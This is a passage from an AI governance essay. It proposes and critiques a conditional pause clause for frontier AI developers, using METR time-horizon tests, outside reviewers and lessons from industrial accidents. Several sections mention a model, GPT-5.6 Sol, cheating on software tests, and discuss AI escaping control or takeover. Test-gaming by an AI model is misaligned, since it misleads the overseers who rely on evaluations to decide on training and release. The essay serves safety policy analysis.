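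The clause also does not say when a result is due. The developer could agree that METR's middle estimate of 71 hours looks alarming, ask for a new measurement and keep training while it waits. The request would be reasonable, because METR had no data for several informative long tasks when it left out the cheating attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* also reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were designed to take 16 hours or more. But long tasks are slow to prepare, since a 24-hour task takes a skilled person three working days. If time horizons doubled every four months, a 24-hour horizon would grow to about 34 hours during a two-month wait. By then the developer might have a newer model that needed its own test.

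Finally, the developer could say that the test is unreliable, and METR would agree, because it does not trust its readings above 16 hours. The clause sets its limit above that point, so any reading high enough to trigger the pause would come with a warning from METR that it is unreliable.

The developer might be right to dismiss the reading. METR concluded from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models. But part of that evidence was test scores that OpenAI supplied, and METR's agreement with OpenAI required the company to review and approve the published evaluation. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review. It also says the public should not rely on the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

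### The clause rewritten

A stronger version, also invented, might read:

> The developer will test its most capable model every three months during training. It will stop training the model, and will not release it, if the 50 per cent time horizon reaches 24 hours on the named test suite, counting cheating as success. A result that the testers consider unreliable, or no result 30 days after a test falls due, counts as reaching the limit. Only a named reviewer outside the project may let work resume or grant an exception. Each exception expires after 14 days, and the developer will publish it and the reason for it within a week. Nobody may loosen this clause between the day a test falls due and the day the reviewer closes the case.

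Setting the scoring rule in advance prevents the developer from choosing a method after seeing the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults Anthropic on a similar point, because one of its research thresholds had a number but no stated way of measuring it. But a fixed rule will sometimes be wrong. For example, a rule that counts cheating as success would trigger a pause for a model that had found a bug in the test but could not do the task honestly. The rule will also become outdated as models find new ways to cheat.

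Counting an unreliable result as a trip reverses the developer's incentives, because a poor test now stops it instead of letting it carry on as the original clause did. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* similarly argues that developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, rather than wait until it is definitely dangerous. Plants make a similar choice when a technician sets a faulty sensor to its tripped state, which leads to false trips. For AI developers, the disruption would be severe at first. METR had already put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the edge of what it can measure, so a developer that adopted this clause with the existing test suite might have to stop at once. It would then have to pay for longer tests before it could train its next model.

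The deadline prevents an endless wait for a better measurement, but it may lead to hurried testing. Anthropic cited that risk when it lengthened its own interval between tests. With three months between tests and 30 days for the result, about four months can pass between one test and the result of the next. At the assumed rate of growth, a model that was just under 24 hours at the first test could be near 48 by then. To be fairly sure of stopping by 24 hours, the developer would have to set the limit at 12, which is the kind of buffer Karnofsky recommended.

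An outside reviewer has less to lose from a delay than the developer does. But at Sterigenics, the supervisor who gave permission shared the technicians' mistake, and at Formosa's Delaware City plant, the person with the second key never saw which valve it opened. So the reviewer needs to understand the tests and have direct access to the results. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds that the criteria and monitoring tools should be independent of the system under evaluation, which would rule out letting a model help grade itself. Outside review takes up the developer's time and requires it to share confidential information, and few people are qualified to do the job.

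The reviewer also needs a standard for ending the pause. A commentary from the National University of Singapore criticised Anthropic's pause proposal for having no exit criteria, without which it said a pause is "merely a deferral". The NRC's rule for Three Mile Island had such criteria: a minimum running time and a margin to boiling. A safety case is less exact, but the reviewer could at least say in advance what it must cover.

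Publishing exceptions would let outsiders see whether they had become routine. Publication could also reveal a model's progress to rivals or a weakness to attackers, so the reviewer would have to allow some redaction. If publication is too embarrassing, staff may look for an informal way round the clause, as the Rotterdam operators did with their old switches.

The ban on amendments would stop a developer from moving the limit when a model is about to reach it, but the developer might have to keep a limit it knows is wrong for months. The clause therefore lets the developer tighten the limit at any time. The developer could also avoid the ban by loosening the limit the day before a test is due. Anthropic replaced its entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after announcing that its latest model had not crossed it, so a ban that applied only during testing might not have prevented the change.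 Requiring three months' notice of any loosening would close most of this loophole, but would also delay sensible corrections.

GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered this clause on two grounds, because its score was above 24 hours when cheating counted as success and METR did not consider any of its estimates robust. The reviewer could then have weighed METR's other evidence and publicly granted a 14-day exception. The pause might well have been unnecessary, but the reviewer would have decided that instead of the developer.

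### AI thresholds have no physics behind them

Engineers can use metallurgy to set the limit for a furnace trip, but no theory establishes that an AI time horizon of 24 hours is dangerous and one of 20 hours is safe. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) notes that reactor accidents follow a fairly limited number of patterns, whereas AI systems have many possible designs and ways of failing. It also argues that failure rates are harder to estimate for AI safeguards, and concludes that many specific nuclear measures do not carry over to AI.

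A developer can start from the harm instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers first define how much risk is acceptable, then use a model of how harm would come about to set the capability threshold. American nuclear regulators also use risk thresholds to help decide which safety measures are adequate. Suppose a developer will accept one chance in 1,000 a year that its model helps someone release a biological weapon, and expects ten serious attempts a year. Each attempt can then have at most about one chance in 10,000 of succeeding with the model's help. The ten attempts are a guess, and so is any estimate of how much a model with a given test score raises the chance of success.

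Such guesses can be very rough. The AI Futures Project gives an example limit that allows each company about a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe a month. It derived the figure partly by assuming that regulation could cut the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 per cent to 40 per cent. It calls this limit enormously high compared with American aviation rules, which allow one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

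The objection is therefore right about where to set the limit, but it is weaker against the rest of the clause. In most of the accidents, the setpoint was not the problem. Bayer's 135°C limit would have kept residue out of a cold treater, and Formosa's 10 psi limit held the valve shut until the operator attached an air hose. A deadline and an outside reviewer can probably still help when a limit is poorly founded, because neither depends on physics.

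### A rigid rule may be wrong

Karnofsky warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after a year or two. The nuclear regulator similarly issued a rule about circulation pumps after Three Mile Island and had to modify it within four months. A developer that could never revise its trigger would be unable to correct errors like that one.

The rewritten clause allows revision between tests, when the developer is not yet facing a pause. It can't easily handle a test that nearly always gives an unreliable result. The reviewer would grant one exception after another, and everyone would learn to expect them, much as a crew learns to dismiss a trip that is usually false. A cap on consecutive exceptions would prevent this but make the rule rigid again. The only good solution is a better test, which testers may not be able to build in time.

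Waiting for more knowledge before writing any trigger is risky too. Michael Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* against waiting to pause until AI matches human ability. The AI Futures Project points out that by the time people agree a milestone has arrived, developers may already have passed more dangerous ones. Its members disagree about whether to slow development sharply now, but they all favour trying a moderate slowdown immediately so that governments and companies can learn how to do it. A short pause under an imperfect trigger would give them some of the same experience.

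### A lone pause may help careless rivals

The accidents offer little help in answering this objection, because a refinery that shuts down a furnace may lose business to a competitor but does not make the competitor's furnace more likely to explode. If a careful AI developer stops, a less careful one may become the first to build a dangerous system.

Anthropic argues that one company could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change who is in front. An article in Lawfare takes the same view. Even PauseAI (2024), which campaigns for a halt, does not expect companies or countries to give up their competitive advantage for long while others continue. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off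 if all held back, but each does better by not holding back.

How much a pause would reduce the American lead over China depends on its length. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying them. If that is roughly right, a pause of a few weeks by all the American companies would not lose the lead. A company that paused alone could lose its own lead sooner, since its closest rivals may be only weeks behind.

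For longer pauses the objection is largely correct, and a developer would be unwise to promise one unconditionally. Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that lets a developer stop following its commitments if someone who is not following them is close to building more capable models. But a company can stretch "close" as easily as it can stretch a time horizon. An escape clause is like a safety bypass at a plant and needs the same controls. The developer should have to name the rival and show its evidence to the reviewer, and the exemption should expire unless the reviewer renews it.

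A joint pause would remove much of the problem, but each company would need to know that the others had really stopped. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Scher and colleagues think their chip-tracking system could work if governments adopted it now, but accept that the political will does not exist.

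### Stopping can do harm

At Chernobyl, inserting the control rods to shut down the reactor set off the power surge. The usual comparison between an AI pause and an emergency reactor shutdown leaves this out. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), for example, cites reactor shutdown systems as a model for automatic "circuit breakers" in AI, though it acknowledges that containing an AI system that had escaped control could mean disrupting computer infrastructure indiscriminately and causing widespread damage to other users.

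Stopping a training run is much milder, because the developer can save the model and return to it later, losing mainly time and money. Withdrawing a model that people already use could do more harm, especially if hospitals or security teams depend on it. A developer might also use the model to monitor other AI systems, and switching it off would leave them unwatched. Three Mile Island is a better guide here than Chernobyl, because its reactor shut down within seconds but still needed cooling for hours. This suggests that a pause clause should list what must keep running, such as monitoring and security work.

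The more serious danger may come at the restart. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could use a pause to generate training data for later, and that human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Under a long international pause, unused computing power could also build up and cause very rapid progress once the agreement ended. A developer resuming work after a pause would have much the same reasons to hurry as a crew restarting a plant. The reviewer could require the developer to resume in stages, with a new test before each increase in computing power.

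Chernobyl is also weaker evidence against stopping than it first appears. Inserting the rods was dangerous because the reactor's design was faulty and the crew had let the reactivity margin fall far below its limit. Shutting down when the margin first reached that limit would probably have been safe. An AI developer can test its own shutdown procedure in advance by rehearsing it on a small training run, while monitoring staff watch for anything that fails when the run stops.
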